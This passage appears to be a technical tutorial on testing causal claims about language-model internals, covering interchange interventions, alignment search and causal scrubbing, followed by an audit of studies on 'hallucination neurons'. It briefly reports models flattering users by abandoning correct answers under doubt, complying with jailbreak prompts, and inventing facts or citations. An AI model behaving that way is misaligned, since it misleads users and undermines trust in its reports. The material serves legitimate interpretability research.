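The 2021 study tested a realistic network, a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The causal model was a tree that compares matching phrases and combines the results. One of its variables held the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases. For each variable and each candidate location, the researchers ran the swaps on all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples.

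They didn't expect a perfect match, so they looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted result. For almost every variable, they found a location that worked on a substantial set. The sets were much smaller for an older type of network, which was correct on only 46% of test examples, compared with 88% for BERT.

The comparison with probes is the most useful part of the study for anyone testing a hallucination feature. Probes detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly all the locations tested, but swaps changed the answer as predicted at only a few. Most locations therefore contained the information but did not supply it to the computation in the way the causal model required.

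### What the known-entity studies tested

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for something like *K* in Gemma 2 models. They sorted athletes, films, cities and songs by whether the model could recall facts about them, then searched for sparse-autoencoder features that separated the two groups in all four categories. Some features were active on known names and others on unknown ones.

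They then steered the chat version of the model by adding the features' directions to the residual stream. Adding the unknown-entity direction could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, and adding the known-entity direction could make it invent facts about entities when it would otherwise have refused to answer. Because the autoencoders came from the base model, before chat training, the researchers suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism. The directions also affected the attention of later heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the last token.

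In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model with interpretable features in place of the MLP neurons, used it to trace how features influence one another, and tested the result by intervening on the original model. Features for declining to answer were active by default, and features for known entities inhibited them. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. The researchers could change whether it answered by strengthening or weakening the relevant features.

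Both studies go well beyond correlation, because altering the features changed the behaviour in the expected direction. However, steering adds an amount that the researcher chooses, while an interchange intervention uses the value from a real second prompt. Grant and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature values by up to 15 in some experiments. A feature that changes the model's decision when amplified that much may contribute little at its usual strength.

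| Part of the hypothesis | Does steering test it? | What else would test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the feature changes whether the model answers | Yes | |
| The natural difference between known and unknown entities is enough to change the decision | Only at natural strength | Swaps between prompts that differ in *K* |
| Other differences between entities don't act through the feature | No | Swaps between prompts that agree in *K* |
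| No other part of the model carries *K* to the output | No | Causal scrubbing |

### Scoring the swaps

Few components pass on every pair, so *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) measures partial success by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. In one of its examples, a small network gets all four possible inputs right. The causal model has two inner variables, so there are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 possible swaps. The network gives the predicted output on 26 of them, an IIA of 81.25%. Correct answers on ordinary inputs therefore don't show that a network computes them the way the causal model does.

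Suppose a researcher tests a component for *K* with 200 pairs of questions. In 100 pairs, one entity is known and the other isn't, so the swap should change the reply from an answer to a refusal or the reverse, and it does in 62. In the other 100 pairs, both entities are known or both are unknown, so the swap should leave the decision unchanged, and it does in 90. The IIA is (62 + 90)/200 = 0.76.

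This sounds respectable until one works out the score of a component that does nothing. Swapping its value never changes the reply, so it fails on every pair that differs in *K* and succeeds on every pair that agrees:

| | Pairs that differ in K | Pairs that agree in K | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component under test | 62 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.76 |
| Component that does nothing | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.50 |

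The score also depends on the mix of pairs. If *p* is the share of pairs that differ in *K*, and the success rates in the two groups are *s₁* (differing) and *s₂* (agreeing), then

IIA = p · s₁ + (1 − p) · s₂

A component that does nothing scores 1 − *p*. If only 10% of pairs differ in *K*, it scores 0.90 and the component under test scores 0.87, so the useless component now ranks higher even though neither component has changed. Researchers should therefore always report the two success rates separately.

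Geiger and colleagues dealt with this in the 2021 study by focusing on what they call impactful pairs, for which the swap should change the output. But those pairs aren't sufficient either, because a component that carries everything about the entity, including its name and nationality, could score 100% on them. The pairs that agree in *K* are needed to show that nothing else in the component affects the decision.

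It helps to split the groups once more, by the direction of the swap. The totals of 62 and 90 might consist of the following:

| Base entity | Source entity | Predicted reply | Swaps that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Unknown | Declines | 48 of 50 |
| Known | Known | Answers | 41 of 50 |
| Unknown | Known | Answers | 14 of 50 |
| Unknown | Unknown | Declines | 49 of 50 |

When the base entity is known, swapping in a value from an unknown entity causes a refusal in 48 of 50 cases, compared with 9 for a value from another known entity. General damage from the swap therefore probably causes some of the refusals, but most depend on the source. When the base entity is unknown, a value from a known entity produces an answer in 14 cases, compared with 1 for a value from another unknown entity. The component can make this model decline much more reliably than it can make it answer, but the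 weaker effect, in the third row, matters most for a claim that the component causes hallucination.

Sorting replies only into "answers" and "declines" can also hide that a swap transferred more than *K*. Suppose the researcher swaps the whole residual stream at the entity's name from a question about Lionel Messi into one about Michael Jordan. The model answers, as predicted, but it may say "football". The test would count this as a success even though the swap transferred the athlete's identity. If the component carries only *K*, the answer should still be "basketball". The causal model therefore needs a second variable for the entity's identity, and the researcher has to check the content of the answers when both entities are known.

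Finally, the intact model must follow the hypothesis on the prompts used. If it answers a question about an unknown entity before any intervention, even a component that does nothing will fail the test on some pairs that agree in *K*. Geiger and colleagues kept only the examples that the network originally got right.

### Learning where the variable is

A variable need not be confined to one neuron or one autoencoder feature. Geiger and colleagues' later treatment gives an example with two inputs, *X₁* and *X₂*, which can each be 0 or 1. The network should output 1 only if both are 1. Its two inner neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

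| Input (X₁, X₂) | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | −0.34 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher thinks the second neuron carries *X₂*. Copying that neuron's value from the run on input (1, 1) into the run on input (1, 0) gives the state (0.94, 0.60). The causal model predicts an output of 1, but this network outputs 0 because no real input produces that state. If the researcher first undoes the rotation, the two original states become (1, 1) and (1, 0). Copying the second number from the first state into the second then gives (1, 1), and the network outputs 1 as predicted. The network does carry *X₂*, but along a direction that involves both neurons.

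Distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns such a rotation from data. For *K*, it would work as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions *k*, and begin with an arbitrary rotation of the residual stream.
2. Run the base and source prompts and rotate both states.
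3. Replace the first *k* coordinates of the base state with those of the source state, rotate the result back, and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the output with the causal model's prediction, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the predicted output becomes more likely. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
5. After training, measure IIA on new pairs.

This is the single-direction patch that Makelov and colleagues examined when *k* = 1, and it patches several orthogonal directions when *k* is larger. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used rotated subspaces of this kind to test causal models of Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter language model.

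DAS can find a variable that no single neuron or feature represents, but searching for it weakens the evidence. Swapping one feature chosen in advance tests the hypothesis once, whereas DAS tries many directions and keeps those that produce the predicted output, which may include ones that act through a dormant pathway. A larger *k* gives the search more freedom.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes the variable and leaves everything else alone. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead preserves what is relevant under the hypothesis and randomly replaces everything else.

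To test the hypothesis about *K* on a question about a known entity, a researcher replaces the aligned component's value with its value from another random prompt about a known entity. Under the hypothesis, these values are interchangeable. The researcher also replaces every activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with its value from a random prompt, which can have any value of *K*. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still answer. For a causal model with several steps, the researcher works backwards from the output and applies the same rule at each step.

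The result is usually given as the share of the original performance that survives:

recovered share = (scrubbed − random) / (intact − random)

Suppose the intact model's decision matches *K* on 95% of prompts, a fully randomised model's on 50%, and the scrubbed model's on 77%. The recovered share is (77 − 50)/(95 − 50) = 0.6, so the hypothesis is missing something that affects the decision.

The simple hypothesis about *K* would probably fail badly, because later layers also depend on information that the prompt contains a question. The researcher would have to add this to the causal model, along with anything else the decision requires. Scrubbing is therefore a good test of completeness, and can reveal a second route for *K* that swapping one component would miss. But it doesn't favor simple hypotheses. If a hypothesis treats every detail of the prompt as relevant, scrubbing has nothing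 to replace, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score without explaining anything. Scrubbing also combines activations from many prompts, which Grant and colleagues list as a deliberate source of states that the model doesn't reach naturally. A poor score may be partly due to those states.

### A flexible enough map fits almost anything

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens without the restriction. They prove that under five assumptions, some map aligns any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it, and gives a perfect IIA. The assumptions are:

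- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart;
- every output is reachable from some state of each layer;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The proof uses a map built with complete knowledge of the network. Each input produces a different internal state, so the map can in effect identify the input from the state, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and return a new state that makes the network produce that output. The algorithm is then in the map and not necessarily in the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

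They also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. One experiment tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, the task with two names. The hypothesis was that the model first determines the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to pick the name. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA was close to 100% even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. In small networks trained to compare pairs of vectors, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% before the networks had learned anything.

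The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it can't always be learned. A third hypothesis was that the small networks copy their first input before comparing anything. IIA for this hypothesis stayed around 50%, even with a non-linear map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it memorised the swaps and scored above 99% on those examples. It hadn't learned a general rule, because when they trained it on 1.28 million examples, it didn't exceed 55% even on the training set.

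### Held-out names, linear maps and random networks

The same study shows how well three safeguards work. The first is to test on new pairs, which exposes memorisation only if the entities in those pairs are also new. In the main experiment with names, the test sentences were new but the names were not, and random models passed. With new names as well, even the flexible map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it still worked perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. The test set for *K* should therefore contain new entities, preferably of a type absent from training.

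The second safeguard is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to use one of two algorithms that solve the same logical task, then tested each network for both. With linear maps, the algorithm that the network had learned scored almost perfectly, while the other scored around 0.75 in one experiment and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, both scored almost perfectly. Restricting the map therefore preserved the difference between a right explanation and a wrong one. It also puts the earlier IIA of 0.76 in perspective, since a wrong algorithm can score about as much. (The mix of pairs was different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.)

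A linear map would miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. Some features of language models need several dimensions, but DAS can handle those by using a larger *k*. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. In their later treatment, Geiger and colleagues also worry that a linear framework is too restrictive, and would leave the choice of map to experiment.

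A linear map is the sensible first choice for *K*, because the known-entity studies already found directions that affect the behaviour. If it fails, a non-linear map may be worth trying, but its success would be much weaker evidence.

The third safeguard is to run the whole search again on a network with random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so its score shows how much the map can achieve by itself. This is a better baseline than the score of a component that does nothing, because it includes the advantage of searching. Linear maps need this baseline too. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. A related control keeps the trained network but assigns the labels "known" and "unknown" to entities at random, so that the search can succeed only by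 memorising names.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

A good score on new entities, with a linear map and a low score for the random network, still doesn't show that the explanation is the only one. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also align with the same network, and one algorithm could align with different subspaces.

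Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The residual stream carries information through many layers, so *K* may pass the test at several of them. This is a problem for the claim that one particular layer holds *K*, but not for the claim that *K* affects the decision. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that, for some purposes, an explanation may not need to be unique as long as it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it.

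The choice between explanations often matters for a claim about what causes hallucination. The component might carry "this entity is known" or "an answer to this question is available". These two variables usually agree, since models can answer most simple questions about famous people. If they agree on every pair in the test, both explanations get the same IIA, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them.

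Lindsey and colleagues describe a case that could help distinguish "entity is known" from "answer is available". Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. They suggest that the model recognised his name and so didn't decline, although it couldn't recall his papers. A researcher could use such a prompt as the source and a question about an invented researcher as the base. The swap should make the model invent a paper if the component carries "entity is known", but the model should still decline if the component carries "answer is available".

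### Pairs that differ in more than the named variable

The pairs may allow a rival explanation even if nobody has proposed one. Famous names differ from invented ones in more than whether the model knows them. They are more common in the training text, often consist of fewer tokens, and are associated with a nationality and a profession. If the component carries information about any of these differences, and later layers use that information to determine whether the model answers, the swap will change the reply as predicted.

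None of the three safeguards solves this. New entities have the same confounds as the old ones. A linear map can find the direction for "common name" as easily as the one for *K*. A random network has learned neither, so comparing against one doesn't distinguish them.

The remedy is to include pairs that separate the variables. A common name such as "John Miller", with no further description, may refer to nobody the model knows about, while some well-documented scientists have rare names. If values from common but unknown names make the model answer, the component probably carries something closer to familiarity with the words. The researcher should also match the prompts' token counts, because a swap at the wrong position can fail for reasons unrelated to *K*. Matching everything is rarely possible, so the researcher should list the uncontrolled differences alongside the claim.

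### Later layers can respond to a swap

Self-repair affects interchange interventions as well as ablations. Suppose a component adds 2 to the margin for answering if the entity is known and subtracts 2 if it isn't. A later component opposes it by adding −0.6 times its value, and the rest of the model adds 0.9 for known entities and subtracts 0.9 for unknown ones. The table shows a question about a known entity:

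| | Component | Later component | Rest | Margin | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0.9 | 1.7 | Answers |
| Value from an unknown entity | −2.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Answers |
| The same, later component frozen | −2.0 | −1.2 | 0.9 | −2.3 | Declines |

The swap fails and would lower the component's IIA, even though it reduced the margin by 1.6. The failure shows that this component alone doesn't determine the reply, but not that the component carries something other than *K*.

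Ahmad and colleagues observed this kind of response when language models judged statements as true or false. They varied the signal on a scale where +1 is its unaltered value, −1 is its value on a matched second input, and 0 is the midpoint, so a swap is at −1 and removal is at 0. Most of the directions they examined in later layers opposed the signal roughly in proportion to it over this whole range. A full swap changes the signal twice as much as removing it does, so it also produces about twice the compensation, and the share of the change that these directions offset stays about the same.

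They also swapped the one or two neurons that mattered most in each of four models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping one neuron cut the model's preference for the right answers, summed over a true and a false statement, by more than half, from 7.78 to 3.67 logits. On average, the model still gave its original answers, so a researcher who counted only changed answers could give this neuron a very low IIA. Not all of the remaining preference is due to compensation, because other components carry the signal too.

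For pairs that differ in *K*, a researcher should therefore report both the average change in the margin and the share of replies that changed. If the margin shifts far in the predicted direction but the reply rarely changes, the next step is to swap several components together or freeze those suspected of compensating, with the same controls as for ablations.

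## Worked audit: do "hallucination neurons" drive hallucination?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *H-Neurons* that, in six language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, fewer than one in a thousand MLP neurons are enough to predict fairly well whether a model's answer is false. They named these H-neurons, short for hallucination-associated neurons, and found that scaling their activity up or down changes how the models behave. Others have since repeated and extended parts of the work, and their results give little support to the idea that these neurons cause false answers.

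### Two claims under one name

Gao and colleagues argue that H-neurons control over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is only one form of it. In all their intervention experiments, they measure compliance and do not report how often a model gives a false answer to an ordinary factual question.

Later papers sometimes conflate effects on compliance with effects on factual errors. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) cites the H-neuron work as showing that suppressing these neurons reduces errors on factual questions. An audit has to treat the two claims separately, because the neurons could affect compliance without affecting factual errors.

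### Selecting the neurons

Gao and colleagues gave each model questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers, and sampled ten answers per question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly and never declined to answer. They used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that stated the answer.

At each token, they measured the size of each neuron's contribution to the output of its MLP:

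contribution = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

where *h_j* is the vector from neuron *j* and *h* is the whole output of the MLP. Gao and colleagues averaged this number over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. They then trained a linear classifier to pick out the answer tokens of wrong responses. Its training minimises

prediction error + λ · (sum of the weights' absolute values)

The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero. The H-neurons are the neurons that keep a positive weight. In Gemma 3 4B they make up about 0.01% of 348,160 neurons, or roughly 35.

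The contribution is a length, so it doesn't show whether a neuron pushes the model towards the false answer or away from it. It is also measured on the answer's tokens, which are already in the text when the model processes them, so the MLP's output there can only affect later tokens. If the answer is a single token, a neuron's activity on that token can't have caused it. A neuron that reacts to a dubious answer could therefore be selected as easily as one that helps to produce it. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a later detector, avoids the timing problem by reading neurons at the last token of the prompt, before there is any answer. It includes no interventions and makes no causal claim.

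Gao and colleagues chose *λ* partly by checking how well the model did on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This helps exclude neurons that the model needs for other purposes. But good TriviaQA performance under suppression is then partly a result of the selection, so it isn't independent evidence about the neurons.

Anyone repeating the work should also check the labels, because 1 means a wrong answer in the paper's text but a correct answer in its printed formula. If the code followed the formula, the positive weights would mark neurons that are more active on correct answers.

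### Prediction

On TriviaQA, classifiers that used H-neurons classified 70.1% to 83.6% of answers correctly, depending on the model. Classifiers that used the same number of random neurons got 56.1% to 68.4%, and guessing would give 50%. The H-neuron classifiers also did better on a second set of general questions and on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine with a made-up name, they did better in five of the six models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the H-neuron classifier scored 43.1% and the random-neuron classifier scored 50.6%.

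The classifiers also predicted hallucination in the models' base versions, before instruction tuning, and Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons originate in pre-training. This result is further evidence that the neurons predict hallucination, but it doesn't show whether they cause it.

The signal seems to depend on the domain. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* repeated the neuron selection in five models and six domains, including law, finance and computer code. Classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the others (0.5 is chance). In a few cases, the neurons that predicted errors in one domain predicted correct answers in another. However, some of these domains are classification tasks, such as labelling the sentiment of financial news, where a wrong label would not usually count as a hallucination.

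H-neurons therefore pass the first test, prediction on fresh inputs, at least for factual questions.

### Scaling the activity from 0 to 3

To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of every H-neuron by a factor *α* between 0 and 3. They used four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|
| FalseQA | Answering a question with a false premise without correcting it |
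| FaithEval | Following made-up information in the prompt |
| Sycophancy | Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one when the user expresses doubt |
| Jailbreak | Giving harmful information in response to a prompt that tries to bypass safety training |

Compliance generally rose with *α* on all four. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. Judging by the plotted compliance rates, these slopes appear to be in percentage points per unit of *α*. If so, going from full suppression to triple activity raised compliance by only about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

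Some of the curves weren't monotonic. On FalseQA and Jailbreak, compliance dipped in some models at intermediate values of *α*. On Sycophancy, Gemma 3 4B became more compliant and then less compliant as *α* increased. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push the model's internal state off-distribution.

That is plausible, but they didn't check whether the curves turn where the scaled values leave the neurons' natural range. They prove that a neuron's contribution to its MLP's output grows almost in proportion to *α*. This describes the size of the intervention but not how later layers respond to it.

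Some of the reversals may also have simpler explanations. The Jailbreak benchmark has 390 prompts, and the models sampled their responses at random. At a compliance rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so a small dip may be noise. The Sycophancy score counts only questions that the model first answers correctly. If scaling changes which questions those are, the score can change even if the model's tendency to give in stays the same.

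### Missing controls

Gao and colleagues compared how well H-neurons and random neurons predict hallucination, but they report no comparison with random neurons for the scaling experiments. The scaling results therefore can't establish that scaling H-neurons affects compliance more than scaling other neurons would.

General damage would explain the results on some of the four benchmarks better than others. A model has to read and use made-up information in a prompt to follow it, so damage should usually lower the FaithEval score. On FalseQA, a garbled answer that fails to correct the premise might count as compliance. On Jailbreak, damage could weaken the model's refusals or produce nonsense that the judge rates as harmless. The rise in the FaithEval score under amplification is therefore the hardest result to attribute to damage, but only a random control would show how much of it is specific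 to H-neurons.

Gao and colleagues also don't report trying a second replacement value, such as the mean, or testing whether scaling the neurons affects unrelated abilities. They concede that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination effectively.

### A repeat that measured accuracy

In September 2026, Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. They then measured how scaling the selected neurons changed the share of correct answers, using random neurons from the same layers as a control. Each condition used 500 questions and five random seeds.

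| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 9 | 7 |
| Accuracy, unchanged | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Accuracy, neurons suppressed (α = 0) | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Accuracy, neurons amplified (α = 2) | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Accuracy, random neurons | 0.482 | 0.504 |

Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy, and so did amplifying them. If the neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should turn some of those answers into correct ones or refusals, so accuracy should rise or stay level. The drop in both cases looks more like the effect of mild disruption than of turning a cause of hallucination down and up.

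The comparison with random neurons is also weak. In Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of one point, or five questions in 500. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the selected neurons lowered it. Changes this large from a control suggest that the measurement is noisy.

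Cavus and colleagues conclude that the effect is statistically significant and exceeds the random baseline, but their significance test compares the suppressed model with the unchanged one, not with the random control. The p-values, below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma, may also be too small, because the test probably pooled the five seeds. MedGemma's drop of 0.9 points is only four or five questions out of 500, which would give a p-value of 0.026 without pooling only if nearly all the changed answers changed in the same direction. The seeds also seem to share most of their questions, since accuracy would typically vary by about 2 points between seeds if each used new questions, and the reported spread for Gemma is 0.3 to 0.4 points. Pooling would then treat repeated answers to the same question as independent.

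The original study's claim could still be true, partly because Cavus and colleagues, unlike the original study, count a refusal as a wrong answer. If suppression made the model more cautious, as the over-compliance hypothesis predicts, it would decline some questions that it used to get right by guessing. Accuracy would then fall even if false answers became rarer. The shares of correct, false and declined answers would show whether this happened, but Cavus and colleagues report only accuracy.

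The two studies also selected neurons differently. Gao and colleagues scaled only neurons with positive weights, while Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, so their sets may include neurons that are more active on correct answers. Suppressing both kinds together could cancel or reverse an effect.

### Why the selected neurons are not unique

Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the selection finds particular neurons or arbitrary members of larger groups. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a sparse classifier needs only one of them, and small differences in the data determine which one it keeps.

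Across three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the selection. When the researchers resampled the training data and selected neurons again, the overlap between two selections (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either selection) averaged 0.45 to 0.69. They also trained a classifier with a penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons. Its top-ranked neurons included at most a quarter of the original selection.

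The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections in Gemma did share four neurons, far more than chance would produce, and one neuron in layer 16 appeared in MedGemma's selection as well. No neuron appeared in the selections for all three question sets. Cavus and colleagues suggest ablating the recurring neurons one at a time but have not done so.

Ablating nine neurons could have little effect because many neurons with highly correlated activations stay active. But the correlation doesn't prove that those neurons replace the contribution of the ablated ones, since two neurons can respond to the same prompts and write completely different vectors to the residual stream.

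### Two null results

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* also includes an experiment that scales the neurons' activity in three models, using 200 questions from each of six domains. Setting the neurons to zero raised the hallucination rate within a domain by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), and tripling their activity lowered it by 0.06 points. Random neurons had practically no effect at any scale. Unlike the repeat in Gemma, this experiment gives no sign that the selected neurons have even a small effect on hallucination.

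The second null result comes from *Readable but Not Controllable* (June 2026), which tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions based on medical exams and research abstracts. A classifier trained on the neurons of one layer detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86.

Part of that score may come from identifying the type of question. The researchers pooled the four datasets, whose error rates differ greatly. Meditron-7B, for example, was wrong on 74% of MedQA questions and 5% of those in the artificial part of PubMedQA. The second row below gives the AUROC, calculated from the published error rates, of a detector whose only input is which dataset a question comes from.

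| AUROC | BioMistral-7B | Meditron-7B | PMC-LLaMA-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron classifier, all questions | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.767 | 0.863 |
| Knowing only the dataset | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Neuron classifier, MedQA only | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.586 | 0.785 |

In Llama, the classifier clearly detects errors, not just which dataset a question came from. In Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, it predicts errors little better than one could from the dataset's name alone, and within MedQA, the largest dataset, it is not far above chance. Neurons selected on the pooled data may therefore partly encode question format. If so, changing them would be a poor test of whether a hallucination signal has a causal role.

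The information is also spread across many neurons. A classifier using 500 random neurons from the same layer came within 0.01 of the best AUROC in every model. Choosing the most predictive neurons helped mainly when the classifier used fewer than about 50 neurons.

The researchers then steered the models at the layer where detection worked best, using the most predictive neurons or one of two directions that separate wrong answers from correct ones. The "swing", the amount by which the intervention changed the model's output, was 0.012 for selected neurons and 0.008 for random ones, a difference of 0.0042 (95% interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). None of the 16 comparisons, one for each model and dataset, was significant after correction for multiple testing.

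Correctness also stayed flat as the intervention got stronger, which the researchers take as evidence that the intervention wasn't too weak. But the selected neurons' swing was tiny, and the curve could be flat because every strength tested was too low. The study doesn't report whether the same steering could change any other behaviour, which would have helped to show whether it was too weak. The researchers note that intervening on several layers might work, and that several of the comparisons had fewer than 50 wrong answers to test on.

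### Neurons behind fabricated citations

The most favourable evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for references on computer science topics. They checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier), and looked for separate neurons that predict errors in each of these fields.

Their selection method addresses some of the problems that Cavus and colleagues found. It uses a penalty that handles correlated neurons better, repeats the selection on 20 random halves of the data, and keeps only neurons that are selected in more than 60% of the repeats and have a positive weight. With shuffled labels, no neuron passed. The final sets range from 30 neurons for the DOI to 224 for the title, out of 1.77 million.

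They then had the model write new references while they scaled the neurons for one field at a time. The table gives the share of references that were correct in the targeted field:

| Field | Unchanged | Selected neurons set to 0 | Random neurons set to 0 | Selected neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
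| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Suppression raised accuracy for titles and authors by 6.5 and 6.2 points, as it should if the neurons cause errors. It barely changed accuracy for the DOI and lowered it for the year and venue, so the average gain over the five fields was one point. Each condition had about 100 references, so the standard error of each of the two gains is roughly 6 points, even if the references were independent, and both gains could be due to chance.

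Chen and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with random neurons, where suppressing the selected neurons did better in four of the five fields. For titles the advantage was 22.9 points, but 16.4 of those points came from random suppression making the model worse, and only 6.5 from an improvement over the unchanged model. That is a surprisingly large drop from suppressing so few random neurons, and the random draws may have included a few that the model depends on heavily. Chen and colleagues report a single set of random results for all five fields, although the selected sets differ in size, and they don't report matching the random neurons to the selected ones by layer. Across the five fields, the advantage has a p-value of 0.062.

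Quadrupling the selected neurons' activity lowered accuracy in all five targeted fields (p = 0.031, the lowest value this one-sided test can give with five pairs). The researchers didn't amplify random neurons as a control, so the drop may be due to general damage. When they amplified the title neurons, accuracy in every other field also fell sharply, reaching 0% for authors. This result is ambiguous because an invented title often leaves no real publication to check the other fields against. The output kept its required format in 99% of cases, which rules out broken formatting as the cause but not damage to the content.

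Amplifying the DOI neurons had a more specific effect. DOI accuracy fell to 38.1%, while accuracy rose from 48.5% to 57.7% for the year and from 41.2% to 52.6% for the venue. General damage wouldn't normally improve accuracy on two fields. But each condition had about 100 references, so the result needs to be replicated before we can conclude much from it.

An ablation test should check what the model writes, as well as whether the effect is larger than that of ablating random neurons. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino ablated 200 sparse-autoencoder features in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguish known from unknown names. The effect was four to eight standard deviations larger than that of random features, which seemed to offer a way to adjust when the model answers. But when a language model judged the answers, the ablation turned out to have made hallucination worse. On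 questions about known names, wrong answers had increased from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

### Which explanations the data exclude

The simplest explanation for the weak effects on factual accuracy is that H-neurons signal errors without causing them, and these studies don't rule it out. The compliance results suggest that the neurons affect the model's behavior, but don't show that they contribute to factual errors.

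The second possibility is redundancy, which is made more likely by the correlations in Gemma and the success of random neurons in the medical models. However, these findings only concern what a classifier can read from the neurons. To find out whether other neurons can take over the function of the suppressed ones, a researcher would have to suppress whole groups of similar neurons.

Later layers might also compensate. All of these studies measured total effects, and none held later layers fixed or calculated direct effects. Calculating a neuron's direct effect takes little compute, so part of this gap is easy to fill.

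Intervening on a single layer may explain the medical result, but not the others, because those studies scaled neurons across many layers. Scaling by a factor of 0 removes the targeted neurons' activity completely, but this may have only a small effect on the whole signal if thousands of other neurons also carry it.

Low power can hide a small effect but is unlikely to hide a large one. The interval in the medical study rules out an advantage over random neurons of more than about 0.01 in the average swing, but it is weak evidence about individual datasets with few wrong answers. In the repeat by Cavus and colleagues, the true advantage over random neurons could be two or three points, or zero.

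Together, the data make it unlikely that the small sets of neurons tested so far have a large effect of their own on factual accuracy. The data don't show whether these are neurons that merely signal errors, neurons whose role many others can fill, or neurons whose removal later layers compensate for.

### What the four studies tested

| | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues | *Readable but Not Controllable* | Chen and colleagues |
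|---|---|---|---|---|
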